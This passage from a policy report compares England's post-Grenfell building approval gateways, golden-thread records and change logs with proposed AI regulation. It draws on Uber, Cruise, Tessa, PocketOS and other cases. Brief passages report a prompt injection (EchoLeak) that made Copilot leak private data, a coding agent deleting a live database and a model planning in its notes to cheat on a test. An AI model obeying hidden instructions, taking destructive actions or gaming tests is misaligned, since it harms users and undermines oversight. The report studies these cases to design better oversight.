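A careful inspection at Gateway 3 could have found that Kingspan boards had replaced some of the Celotex ones and that the final drawings did not match the wall, but the panels would already have been on the tower. The reviewer knows more at each gateway, and at Gateway 3 can inspect the whole building, but changes also become more expensive. For this reason, Hackitt told the committee that leaving everything to Gateway 3 would be "absolutely nonsensical".

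### The first three years of Gateway 2

By law, the Building Safety Regulator has 12 weeks to decide on a new building and 8 weeks to decide on work to an existing one. Its *Building Control Approval application data* (2025) covers the first 18 months, from October 2023 to March 2025. The regulator made 45% of its decisions in time, but only 2% of those on remediation, which often means replacing dangerous cladding. Even the 45% probably overstates its speed, because refusing an incomplete application is quick. New buildings approved in early 2025 had waited 36 weeks on average, according to FIS (2025), a trade body for interior contractors. Almost half of the 2,108 applications had no decision yet. Of the rest, 31% had been approved and the others were invalid, withdrawn or rejected.

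In 2018 Hackitt predicted that some people would fear delays to new housing, but she saw every reason to expect the opposite, because more care at the start would save work later. Those savings may still come, but by July 2025 she estimated that Gateway 2 was holding up about 30,000 homes. She pointed out that this was a small part of the 1.5 million homes the government wanted, and that insurance, mortgages and market confidence also affect housebuilding. Oram reports that some developers and their financial backers considered data centres and storage instead, which do not have to pass through the gateways.

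The Lords committee reported in December 2025. According to FMJ's *Lords Committee says Building Safety Regulator delays are ‘unacceptable’*, it welcomed the closer scrutiny but warned that the delays were keeping residents in unsafe buildings and raising costs for leaseholders.

Applicants and the regulator explained the delays differently. Oram says that the detailed rules came out only six weeks before they took effect, with no guidance on how much information to send. A single application can contain thousands of drawings, and at first nobody knew what a good application looked like. The regulator also put together a new team for each application, mostly from outside firms, and doing so sometimes took five or six weeks. Applicants complained that these teams asked for documents they already had, and that similar applications got very different responses.

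Hackitt put much of the blame on the applicants. She had seen some of the rejected applications and said they lacked basic things the law clearly required. The regulator's figures support her. About 40% of the unsuccessful applications failed at the first stage, which only checks that all the documents are there. The regulator also analysed a selection of the applications it rejected after that stage. Of those for new buildings, 73% lacked enough detail and 45% described work that would have broken the building regulations. Of those for existing buildings, 43% covered only a small part of the work the applicant planned. The regulator had an interest in showing that applicants were at fault, but poor guidance can hardly explain why so many of them proposed unlawful work. On this evidence, Gateway 2 was slow but was finding the kind of fault it was meant to find.

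A deeper cause was how the industry writes its contracts. Under a design-and-build contract, like the one Rydon had at Grenfell, the contractor completes much of the design while building, so it cannot answer detailed questions before work starts. Hackitt said some firms now take on only projects with two rounds of bidding, so that most of the design is ready before the client signs the final contract. Other firms wanted to carry on as before.

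### Staged approval and shorter waits

The Building Safety Regulator has partly accommodated these firms through "approval with requirements", under which it can let a project start while some questions remain open, provided that the applicant answers them later. It approved 73% of the applications it decided in the period to 24 November 2025, many of them by this route. Hackitt supported the idea on condition that the applicant had a real justification and provided the answers well before Gateway 3.

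Her condition matters because the Grenfell fire strategy was also, in effect, to be completed in stages. Exova promised to analyse external fire spread in a future issue, and the work went ahead without that analysis. Staged approval prevents this only if the applicant must wait for the regulator to accept the missing information before beginning the relevant part of the work.

In August 2025 the regulator began sending applications for new buildings to an "Innovation Unit" with its own in-house reviewers. It also started giving batches of similar projects to one team. Waits have fallen a lot since then, as figures from Housing Today (2026) and the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) show:

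| Median time to approval | Legal limit | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New high-rise buildings | 12 weeks | 43 weeks | 22 weeks | 20 weeks |
| External remediation | 8 weeks | 43 weeks | 33 weeks | 32 weeks |

The approval rate appears to have risen even more, from 31% in the first 18 months to 92% in the latest period, partly because the first figure counts invalid and withdrawn applications as failures and the Building Safety Regulator (2026) now leaves them out. Between May and August 2026 the official rate was 82%, based on 340 decisions. FIS (2026) noted that another 300 applications were invalid or withdrawn. If those count as failures, the rate was about 44%. For new buildings alone, the same method gives about 68%, compared with 23% in the first 18 months, so that improvement is real. The figures don't separate the effects of better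 applications, more helpful reviewers and lower standards.

The regulator has nearly cleared its oldest cases. It had 42 remediation applications from 2024 at the start of 2026 and five by November. In the 12 weeks to 30 May it decided applications covering 14,928 homes and received new ones covering 13,964, which Construction Enquirer's *BSR turns the tide as approvals outpace new home applications* (2026) describes as the first time it had got ahead of demand. But its total caseload grew from 1,505 applications in late June to 1,706 in early October, according to BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026). Part of the rise came from builders who hurried to apply before a new levy took effect on 1 October.

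Approval times have improved most slowly for remediation, where delay does the most direct harm. Parliament created the gateway to keep dangerous cladding off buildings, but slow approvals have also delayed its removal. Loc (2026), in *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow*, reported 33-week waits in October and 4,697 blocks being monitored for possible work. The headline is misleading, because approvals had become faster over the previous year. Still, a 33-week wait is four times the legal limit, and residents spend it living behind cladding that everyone agrees should come off. Applications from 2026 are moving faster, in 22 to 26 weeks.

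Gateway 3 is largely untested. By November 2026 no new building that had passed Gateway 2 had reached it, and most applications were for refurbishments inside existing blocks. Oram thinks Gateway 3 may be riskier for clients than Gateway 2, because by then they have paid for the whole building and cannot yet let or use it. That will also put pressure on the regulator to approve the building.

The government launched an independent review of the whole regime on 7 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *UK Opens Building Safety Review as Housing Delivery Faces Scrutiny* (2026). Professor Jennifer Rubin will examine, among other things, the gateway process and whether the cost of complying is proportionate to the risk. She is due to publish interim findings in spring 2027 and a final report by September. The Building Safety Act requires such a review, and the law firm Freeths had noted in its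 *Third Grenfell progress report* that the government planned one for 2027.

### Where AI gateways could go

An AI product could need to pass a gateway at four points: before a developer starts a large training run, before it releases the model, before anyone uses a product for a risky purpose, and after a major change. Each gateway would govern a different level of the supply chain.

| Gateway | Who would apply | What it could catch | Nearest existing or proposed rule |
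|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Developer | Weak security, or no plan for when to stop | A US proposal to let the government block risky training |
| Before a model's release | Developer | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | The proposed MONITOR Act in the United States |
| Before a risky use | Integrator, with facts from the operator | Faults that matter in one setting | EU conformity assessment and robotaxi permits |
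| After a major change | Whoever makes the change | Updates that make earlier tests out of date | Change plans for medical AI in the United States |

A gateway before training would resemble Gateway 1. A regulator cannot test a model that does not exist yet, but it can ask how the developer will protect the model from theft, how often it will run tests during training and what result would make it stop. Companies that rent out chips could help to enforce this gateway. A very large training run needs so many chips that the supplier would probably notice, and the law could forbid it to supply them without proof of approval. The EU AI Act's rule is much weaker, since a developer must notify the European Commission when the training of a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations but does not have to wait for permission.

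Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed stricter controls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause but wants the government to have the power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would cover a use that a release gateway would miss, because a developer can use a new model for in-house research long before any customer sees it.

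Amodei's proposed wait is about 9 to 13 weeks, close to the 12 weeks that English law allows for a decision on a new tower. A fixed wait is not a gateway by itself, because it ends whether or not anyone is satisfied that the model is safe. It helps only if somebody tests the model during the wait and can extend it when the results are bad. His other proposals, for outside testing and for evaluators inside AI companies, would have to provide that testing and the power to extend the wait.

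Three proposals in the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None was law in early December 2026, according to the AI policy publication Transformer in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Only the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would clearly require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If the regulator is overworked, an approval requirement delays the release, whereas a power to block lets it go ahead unless the regulator acts in time.

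Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so a developer might not know what it had to prove, a complaint builders made in 2023. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Evaluators present during training could raise problems while they are still easy to fix, much as staged approval should in building. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. That is a long time in AI, but the builders' experience with six weeks' notice suggests that some of the delay would be useful.

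A release gateway is a regulator's last chance to stop an open-weight model. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can withdraw it later, so a mistaken approval is easier to correct.

### Approval for a particular use

Europe's main check applies to the finished product. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a "conformity assessment" before selling it or putting it into service. The provider checks the system against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration that it complies, and adds the CE mark, a label European law also uses for products from toys to lifts.

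For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider does all this itself. An independent body is required only in some cases, mainly certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. Self-assessment is not a gateway in Hackitt's sense, because nobody outside the company has to be satisfied before the system is released. Studio E and Harley could both have signed a self-assessment of the Grenfell cladding in good faith. Self-assessment can still make a company do work it would otherwise skip, and regulators can punish a false declaration.

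These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards for companies to follow were not ready. Gateway 2 also lacked guidance, but the British government did not wait for it, whereas the Commission proposed to wait for the standards. As a result, conformity assessment has no record to compare with Gateway 2's.

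The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must authorise many medical devices before sale, has a useful way to handle updates. Since 2022 the law has allowed it to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will test each one and what counts as a pass, and assesses the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Any change outside the plan may need one.

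Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in lung scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from a new make of scanner if the new version finds at least as many tumours in a fixed set of test scans as the old one did. The plan could not allow the company to start offering the software for broken ribs. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, a system that keeps learning does not need a second assessment for changes that the provider specified at the first.

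This works because a medical device has a stated purpose, so the manufacturer knows what to test. The landlord's repairs assistant also has a stated purpose. Its integrator could get agreement in advance to switch to a new version of the underlying model if the assistant still recognises the danger in all 300 test messages. A version that misses one dangerous message in 100 would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing. The test would take minutes to run, but the messages would have to resemble what tenants write. A general-purpose model has no defined list of tasks, so its developer could agree on a change plan only for specific dangers and safeguards.

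### Would a gateway have come in time?

The second test is whether a gateway would have come before the decision that mattered, and whether the regulator would have examined that decision.

Uber decided to rely on a single driver per car from autumn 2017, while Volvo's braking was switched off. Arizona had no approval gateway. A permit at the start of testing would not have been enough, because each car then had two employees. A gateway for major changes would probably have helped, because Uber would have had to apply again before removing one of them, and the regulator would have had to consider that change together with the missing braking.

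Uber's history also shows that a company can avoid a gateway. In December 2016 it tested cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required. When the state revoked the cars' registrations, Uber took them to Arizona. Developers and integrators could avoid an AI gateway in the same way wherever they can easily move their work. This is an argument for placing the gateway where the customers are, since a robotaxi company, for example, has to operate in San Francisco to serve customers there.

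The need for a gateway for changes is even clearer in Tessa's case. The original chatbot would probably have passed any reasonable approval, because its answers were prewritten, it had been through a clinical trial, and its transcripts had been checked for months. A gateway before the generative feature went live would have come in time, and a reviewer who understood eating disorders would have had good reason to object. But Cass believed its contract already allowed the upgrade, and might not have thought it major enough to report. The rule would therefore have to define in advance which changes count as major, and replacing human-written answers with model-generated ones is an obvious candidate.

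Approval gateways almost certainly don't carry over to the PocketOS case. A small company that gives a coding agent access to its own database is making an ordinary business decision, and no regulator could approve every such decision. A release gateway for coding agents might have required Cursor to add a confirmation step before its agent deleted anything important, but it would not have covered Railway's tokens or backups.

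### What Cruise's permits did not catch

Cruise is the hardest case for supporters of gateways, because it had passed several before one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along the street. California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and offering a service to the public. In August 2023, less than eight weeks before the accident, the state's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout San Francisco.

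These gateways came at the right time, before the cars carried paying passengers across the city, but they were weak in what they examined. California granted its permit for a public service largely on the company's own statement that it had tested its cars and was satisfied that they were safe. An agency could therefore issue the permit without examining what a car would do after hitting someone. San Francisco officials did oppose the expansion in August, but mainly because driverless cars had been blocking traffic and fire engines, not because of this danger.

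More miles of ordinary testing would probably not have revealed the fault either, because it appeared only when the car's software misinterpreted a rare double collision. To find it, a regulator would have had to ask for tests of specific emergencies, including one with a dummy trapped under the car. Someone with experience of road accidents might well have thought of that test, because human drivers sometimes drag people too. But it would be hindsight to assume that a regulator would have chosen it from all the possible tests.

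A reviewer might have done better to ask a more general question, such as what the car does when it does not know what it has hit. Cruise would then have had to defend letting the car pull over on uncertain information, and the reviewer would not have needed to imagine the exact accident. A safety case is supposed to make such assumptions explicit, but the California permit did not depend on one.

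The permits did help after the crash. The Department of Motor Vehicles could take Cruise's driverless cars off the road by suspending a permit. A state can stop a company without a gateway, as Arizona's governor did when he suspended Uber's testing within days, but a permit makes it much clearer who can stop the company and what it must do to start again. In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. It could presumably have made that change before the crash if anyone had asked what the cars would do after a collision.

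### Frequent updates and many uses

The most practical objection to AI gateways is that software changes too often. If a developer updates its model every month and a regulator takes 20 weeks to approve each version, as it does with new towers, four more versions will be ready before it approves the first. The developer would then have to hold back improvements or combine them into larger updates that are harder to check. Change plans solve much of this problem by separating routine updates from those that need a new decision. They don't cover unexpected changes, though, and a company that wants to avoid a delay has a reason to class a large change as routine, so a regulator would need to check a sample of the changes that companies class this way.

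One model may also have thousands of uses, and no regulator could approve them all. Hackitt faced a smaller version of this problem, and told the Lords committee that builders should use more standard designs, which the regulator could approve once and the builder could repeat. An AI regulator could similarly approve a product once for a whole class of customers. For example, it could approve the repairs assistant for any landlord whose staff check urgent messages.

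But Hackitt also defended reviewers who reached different conclusions about buildings that looked alike, because the people living in them may have very different needs. Similarly, Tessa's dieting tips might have been acceptable in a general fitness app. An approval for a class of uses therefore has to specify whom the product is for. If the operator wants to offer it to a different group, it must apply again or ask the integrator to.

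The release gateway and the use gateway cannot replace each other. Before release, a regulator can examine dangers that hardly depend on the customer, such as whether the model helps people make weapons, but not whether a landlord has enough electricians. If the regulator checks only uses, hundreds of small integrators must each try to find the same faults in one model, with less access to it than its developer has.

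### Capacity, delay and false comfort

A gateway also needs enough people to operate it. In the last full week of June 2026, about 335 people, two-thirds of them from outside organisations, were working on 1,505 live building control applications for England's high-rise regulator. Hackitt said the whole industry was short of skilled people and that public-sector salaries made recruitment harder. An AI regulator would have to compete for staff with some of the best-paying companies in the world.

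The scope of the rule matters as much as the number of staff. In the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026, 54% of the 403 Gateway 2 decisions concerned refurbishment inside existing buildings, with a median wait of 30 weeks, and only 42 concerned new buildings. Some of the interior work affects fire safety, but reviewers who spend most of their time on it have less left for new towers and dangerous cladding. An AI gateway that covered every customer-service chatbot would probably have the same result. The MONITOR Act limits approval to advanced models, which only a handful of companies can train, so a regulator could review them much more thoroughly.

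Hackitt thinks industry should pay for the regulator, because firms would then have a reason to need less of its attention. This suits the largest AI developers better than small integrators, for whom one application might cost more than a product earns in a year. Large developers also benefit from experience with the rules. Oram welcomes the building regulator's move to give larger building developers their own account managers, but a small firm that applies once gets no such help. Gateways could therefore strengthen the few companies that already have the most power in the AI supply chain. Lower fees, published examples of successful applications and a narrow definition of risky use would reduce this effect but not remove it.

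Delay can endanger people as well as cost companies money, as the wait for cladding repairs shows. If a developer discovers that its model gives dangerous medical advice, customers should not have to use the old version for months while a regulator studies the new one. The rules should let the developer make an urgent repair at once and submit the evidence afterwards. This exception should cover only changes that remove or restrict something, since otherwise companies could call any new feature a repair. The later check would still be worthwhile because even a restriction can go wrong, as when safeguards stopped a shop's chatbot from discussing cleaning products.

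Perhaps the most serious objection is that approval makes everyone else less careful. According to Hackitt, builders before the gateways thought mainly about getting building control to sign off their work. At Grenfell, Rydon and Studio E relied on building control, which in turn relied on them. A new regulator with stronger approval powers could make this worse. The poor applications at Gateway 2 suggest that some firms still expect the regulator to find their mistakes, and an AI developer might do the same when it seeks approval for a model.

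The law can reduce this danger by leaving the whole duty with the applicant after approval, so that "the regulator passed it" is no defence. The regulator can help by rejecting weak evidence quickly and refusing to do the applicant's work for it, although this can easily become the unhelpful silence that builders complained about. It also has to keep checking after approval. The Building Safety Regulator is expanding its site inspections to check that builders follow the designs it approved. The equivalent for AI would be to test the product customers are using, without warning the company, and compare the results with those in its application.

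## Continuous safety records and control of changes

An inspector needs an accurate record of both the finished product and the version a regulator approved to compare them. Hackitt's golden thread should give whoever is responsible for a building that record, including why its designers thought it was safe and what has changed since.

### Four documents and the people who keep them

Hackitt wanted the law to require at least four documents, each with named duty-holders behind it:

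| Document | What it contains | Who starts it | Who updates or finishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital record | The building as planned and then as built, including the products in it | Client | Principal designer and principal contractor |
| Fire and emergency file | The fire strategy and the reason for each precaution | Client | Principal designer and principal contractor |
| Full plans | The detailed design, with evidence that it will be safe | Principal designer | Principal designer, who submits it before work starts |
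| Construction control plan | How the builders will keep to the rules and control changes | Principal contractor | Principal contractor |

When the work ends, the principal contractor makes sure that the digital record and the fire and emergency file reach the building's owner, who must then keep them up to date.

The digital record covers materials and their manufacturers, escape routes and the barriers that stop a fire spreading, and it can include laser scans of the finished building. Hackitt wanted it in an open format, with access limited so that each supplier sees only the part it needs. She also wanted it to include the contracts' safety terms. Owners of older buildings would have to record what they do not know and how they plan to find out, which may mean opening up a wall. The Grenfell fire strategy should have had such an entry, because its analysis of external fire spread was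 missing and people stopped noticing the gap.

Ministers put much of this into law in *The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023*. The client must keep the record electronically, and the system must show who made each change and when. A client that leaves a project has 14 days to give its successor a copy, along with a signed statement that, as far as the client knows, the work complies. The new client then has 28 days to tell the regulator that it has the record or explain why it does not. A liquidator who sells a bankrupt client's project must generally pass on the record too.

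Once people live in the building, the accountable persons take over. If there are several, *Keeping information about higher-risk buildings* makes each responsible for the information on its own part. The housing ministry, then called DLUHC, says in its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Higher-Risk Buildings (Keeping and Provision of Information etc.)* (2024) that they must also share information with others who have an interest in the building. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns that an accountable person who leaves without handing over the record may commit a crime. In guidance issued in June, the Welsh Government (2026) explained a similar duty in Wales for clients and for those responsible for finished buildings.

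### How builders record a change

Under the old rules, Hackitt found, a builder could get plans approved and then change them completely. No general law required anyone to report or record the changes, even if they affected fire safety. She proposed to divide changes into major and minor ones. The 2023 Regulations have three classes:

| Class | Example | What must happen before the work |
|---|---|---|
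| Recordable | Replacing a product with another that meets the same approved specification | The builder enters the change in a log |
| Notifiable | Altering the layout inside a flat | The client also tells the regulator, and work can then start |
| Major | Altering the outside wall, or choosing a product with a worse fire rating | The client also applies to the regulator and waits for approval |

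The regulator has six weeks to decide on a major change. It can move a type of change into a higher class for a particular project. Any change to the assumptions behind the approved design is also major, even if the building itself stays the same.

The principal contractor keeps the log. For each proposed change, the person making the entry must give their name, the change, the reason for it and its class. They must explain how the building will still comply and confirm that they have revised any approved document the change affects. They must also list everyone whose advice they sought, with each person's occupation and a summary of the advice. The government's guidance, *Making changes to a higher-risk building project*, tells applicants to disclose all of this advice, "even if it disagrees with your proposal". If the client drops the proposed change, the entry stays in the log with a note.

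At Grenfell, the move from zinc to aluminium composite panels would have been a major change under these rules. The list of advisers might have been the most useful part of the application, because Exova's fire engineer thought throughout that the cladding would be zinc. The applicant would have had to ask him about the new panels or submit a list without a fire engineer on it. The law does not require anyone to take advice, but the regulator will see if a careless builder leaves the list empty.

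### From the record to the safety case

After people move in, the record becomes evidence for the building's safety case. Hackitt wanted the owner to identify the risks, describe how it controls each one and say who manages the controls. The regulator would review the case about every five years, or sooner after an incident or before a large refurbishment. An owner could leave a risk in place only if removing it would take money, time or trouble grossly out of proportion to the danger.

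Suppose an owner argues that a fire in one flat will not reach the next before firefighters arrive. That argument depends partly on the front doors, so the record should show which doors the builder fitted, how long they resist fire in tests and when somebody last inspected them. During her review, Hackitt learned that a door its maker sold as resisting fire for 30 minutes had failed sooner in a test. An owner with a good record can find out in an afternoon whether its building has that type of door, without sending someone to look at every one. If the building does have it, the owner's argument fails until those doors are replaced.

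### A golden thread "in its infancy"

In July 2025 Hackitt told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that the golden thread was crucial but "in its infancy". Software companies were selling many different versions of it, and she wanted the regulator to say clearly what a record must contain so that owners did not buy something too elaborate or not good enough. She agreed with a committee member that the industry was still not really digital. In 2018 she had been more hopeful, writing that British construction was mature enough to deliver digital data about buildings.

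Gateway 3 will be the first large test, because the applicant must show that every change went through the proper process. In Inside Housing's *How building safety managers can navigate Gateway 3 smoothly*, Leanne Beirne, a director at BTP Architects, says this stage should be a matter of "tying everything up neatly with a little bow", since the regulator has already reviewed the design.

Work on existing buildings has gone less smoothly. Inside Housing reports that the regulator signed off nine such applications in the 12 weeks to September 2026. They took 20 weeks on average, against a legal limit of eight, and another 175 were in progress. At that rate, those would take more than four years, although the pace will presumably increase. The figures do not show how much of the delay came from poor records and how much from a slow regulator. The regulator expects the first application for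 a new building in April 2027. Until then, there is almost no evidence on whether a builder can keep a golden thread intact from the first drawings to the day people move in.

### What an AI record would hold

An equivalent record for the landlord's repairs assistant would have seven parts:

| Part | What it would hold | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which version was behind the assistant on each date | Developer |
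| Training and test evidence | How the developer trained the model, and how often the assistant missed danger in tests | Developer and integrator |
| System instructions | The standing text that tells the model how to sort messages | Integrator |
| Tools and permissions | That the assistant can book electricians but cannot cancel a booking | Integrator and operator |
| Known limits | That it does worse on short, calm messages | Developer and integrator |
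| Changes | Who changed what, when, why and on whose advice | Whoever made the change |
| Logs | Each message, the model's answer and the booking that followed | Mostly the integrator |

The first six parts describe the system, as a building's record does, and the logs record what the system did. Unlike a wall, which does very little until there is a fire, the assistant makes decisions all day, and most of its failures will be visible only in those decisions.

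The lead duty-holder would maintain the record as a whole. Other parties could hold parts of it, as long as the lead duty-holder knew who held each part and had a right to ask for it.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) set out what an investigator would need from such a record. They divide the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors come from how companies built the agent, including its training data and instructions. Contextual factors come from the task and the surroundings, such as a broken tool or a malicious web page. "Cognitive errors" are faults in how the agent handles its inputs, such as overlooking half of a message. The researchers use this term to describe the agent's behaviour, without claiming that an AI system thinks as people do.

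Suppose that the tenant's socket catches fire a week after the assistant marked her message "routine". An investigator might consider four explanations, and would need different information to test each:

| Possible cause | What would confirm it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The program cut off the end of her message | A log of what the program sent to the model | Software firm |
| The instructions kept "urgent" for floods and gas leaks | The instructions in force that day | Software firm |
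| A new version of the model was worse at judging calm messages | The change log, and tests of both versions | Developer |
| The assistant received another flat's repair history | A log of what the landlord's database returned | Landlord |

If any of this is missing, the company concerned can keep blaming the others. The tenant has none of it, so she could report only that she warned the landlord and nobody came. Most public databases of AI incidents contain about as much detail. Ezell and colleagues point out that they rely on news articles and voluntary reports and leave out logs, system details and information about tools.

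Investigators can sometimes find the cause of a failure quickly if they have the right record. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to a change in Grok's system instructions. Outsiders have had to guess much more about EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues found that the public accounts do not explain why Copilot's filters missed the instructions or whether the model failed to recognise them as malicious. An investigator would need Copilot's logs, the change log for its defences and the model's reasoning traces to answer these questions and to judge whether the fix was good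 enough.

Reasoning traces are the working notes that many models write before they answer. They can be very informative. For example, OpenAI's researchers have caught a model planning in its notes to cheat on a test. But the notes do not always match the process that produced the answer, so an investigator should treat them as leads and check them against the rest of the log.

### The documents that already exist

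AI companies already write several documents that cover parts of this record:

| Document | What it covers | What it lacks as a golden thread |
|---|---|---|
| Model card or system card | The developer's tests of a model, sometimes together with its safeguards | Information about any customer's product |
| AI bill of materials | The models, datasets and software inside a product, with their versions | How the parts behave together |
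| EU technical documentation | The design, testing and risks of a high-risk system | Any duty for products that are not high-risk |
| AI safety case | An argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use | A general legal duty to write one |

A bill of materials is probably the easiest of these to produce, because software companies have made similar lists for years to find which of their products contain a faulty component. Neither press investigation identified whose model was behind Tessa's generative feature, but a bill of materials would have shown it. Outsiders can rarely compile one. Cen and colleagues, who mapped the AI supply chain from public documents, say the links between its companies are still poorly documented.

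The EU AI Act comes closest to a golden thread. The provider of a high-risk system must keep its technical documentation up to date and store it for ten years after the system goes on sale. The system must record events automatically, and both the provider and the deployer must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission proposed to postpone these duties, among others.

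Since August 2025, the Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to tell the companies that build on them enough about what the models can and cannot do for those companies to meet their own legal duties. The minimum contents include the model's intended tasks, its size and design, the formats it accepts, the terms of use, and the type and origin of its training data. They do not include test results, although developers of the most powerful models must have those ready for regulators. The software firm in the repairs example could learn how many parameters its model has without learning how often the model misjudges urgency. The general duty to explain the model's limits might cover that error rate, but the firm would have to argue the point with a much larger company. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless their models are powerful enough to pose what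 the Act calls systemic risk.

A safety case would connect all these documents. For the repairs assistant, the main claim might be that no tenant waits more than a day after reporting a dangerous fault. That claim would depend on three others: the model recognises nearly all dangerous messages, staff catch most of those it misses, and an electrician is always on call. Test results support the first of these, the landlord's records of staff checks support the second, and the rota supports the third. When the developer releases a new version of the model, readers can see from the record that the first of these claims rests on tests of the old version, and someone has to repeat those tests. Britain's AI Security Institute has published templates for similar arguments about advanced models, including the argument that a model is not capable enough to help with serious cyberattacks.

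### How much companies disclose

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used AI agents, as they were on 31 December 2025. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries, or about 17%. Safety information was missing much more often, with 135 of 240 entries empty (56%), and only four agents came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself. Nearly all 30 agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies sent substantive comments.

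An empty entry means that the researchers found nothing public, so a company may have done the tests and kept the results to itself. The index also leaves out information about the underlying model, even if its developer has published a long system card. This exclusion makes the figures look worse, but it was reasonable because tests of a model alone cannot show what happens once a company gives it a browser and access to a customer's files.

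Model developers have also become less open, by one measure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academic researchers, scores companies out of 100. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may reflect new questions and newly included companies. Still, the gap between IBM and the lowest scorers suggests that companies are choosing to keep much of this information secret.

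### A change entry for Tessa

Chan and colleagues advised developers of chatbots like Tessa to track every change, and a building's change log shows what that could involve. The entry below uses the log's main headings to record the generative feature that Cass added in 2022, with illustrative details.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed by | The Cass manager in charge of the feature |
| Change | A language model will write a reply when no prewritten answer fits |
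| Reason | Users ask questions that the script does not cover |
| Class | Major, because the design assumed that people had written every answer |
| Assessed by | The researchers who designed Tessa, and a clinician with no stake in Cass. Attach their advice in full |
| Documents to revise | The summary of the clinical trial, the list of known limits and NEDA's description of Tessa to visitors |
| Evidence | Replies to test messages from people at risk, including requests for help with losing weight. Any reply that sets a calorie limit is a failure |
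| Who may refuse | NEDA, for its own website, and the senior manager at Cass who answers for Tessa's safety |
| If it goes ahead | The log marks each reply as prewritten or generated, the designers read a sample every week, and NEDA can turn the feature off |

The designers, who had deliberately avoided generative AI, would very likely have advised against the change unless the test results were good. NEDA would have found it hard to agree to the change against their written advice.

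The right to refuse also depends on how the software is built. Cass added the feature to its chatbots generally, so NEDA could have refused it without closing Tessa only if Cass could leave it off for one customer. An integrator that serves vulnerable people should therefore first build a way to turn features off for individual customers.

Marking each reply as prewritten or generated would also have settled the argument over where Tessa's snack advice came from.

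### Would the missing fact have reached the right person?

The third test is whether a record would have given the missing fact to someone who could use it. In Tessa's case it clearly would have, because the designers and NEDA would have learned about the feature from the change entry before the launch.

A change log would probably have helped someone at Uber see how many safeguards were missing. The entries for switching off Volvo's automatic braking and for delaying Uber's own would each have had to explain why the car was still safe, and both explanations would have relied on an attentive driver. Anyone who proposed giving that driver the note-taking too would have had to revise both. But the log would have worked only if someone had the job of reading it, and Uber's managers rarely watched even the video of their drivers.

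A record would probably not have helped Cruise before the crash, because there is no public evidence that anyone there knew the software could misread a frontal collision. A list of untested situations might have prompted someone to ask about such collisions, but that is much less dependable than recording a known flaw. The next day there was a record, the video of the dragging, but it did not reach the people who briefed the regulators in time.

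A list of tools and permissions would probably have helped PocketOS. Ezell and colleagues name excessive access to tools as a cause of incidents, and recommend recording what each tool lets an agent do and how the agent got access to it. Someone who had to write "this token can delete the live database and all its backups" might well have stopped there. A small company probably wouldn't write such a list by hand for every token, but Railway knew exactly what its tokens could do, so it could have generated the list automatically and shown it to the customer when the token was created.

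### Records that nobody uses

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in September 2006 is a well-known warning about safety paperwork. The reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently written a safety case to find dangers of this kind.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the disaster, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and that careful work on it would have saved the aircraft. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% unclassified, and had not made this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work although its representatives had not read the reports. Haddon-Cave thought everyone involved had treated the safety case as a form to complete because they assumed the Nimrod was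 safe after more than 30 years of flying.

As with the Grenfell fire strategy, an unfinished analysis reassured people who had not read it. This failure also weakens Hackitt's argument that the spread of safety cases through the nuclear, rail, aviation and oil industries is a sign that they work. Their spread mainly shows that regulators believe in them. BAE Systems and the RAF belonged to industries with long experience of safety engineering, so an AI integrator with ten employees is unlikely to do better by completing more paperwork.

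Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but wanted them short, plainly worded and written with the people who use the equipment. That advice suits AI because a language model can now produce a hundred pages of convincing safety argument in minutes, so length is even less of a guide to effort. A regulator would learn more by choosing one claim, such as that staff check a sample of the "routine" messages every day, and asking to see yesterday's sample.

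### Trade secrets and private messages

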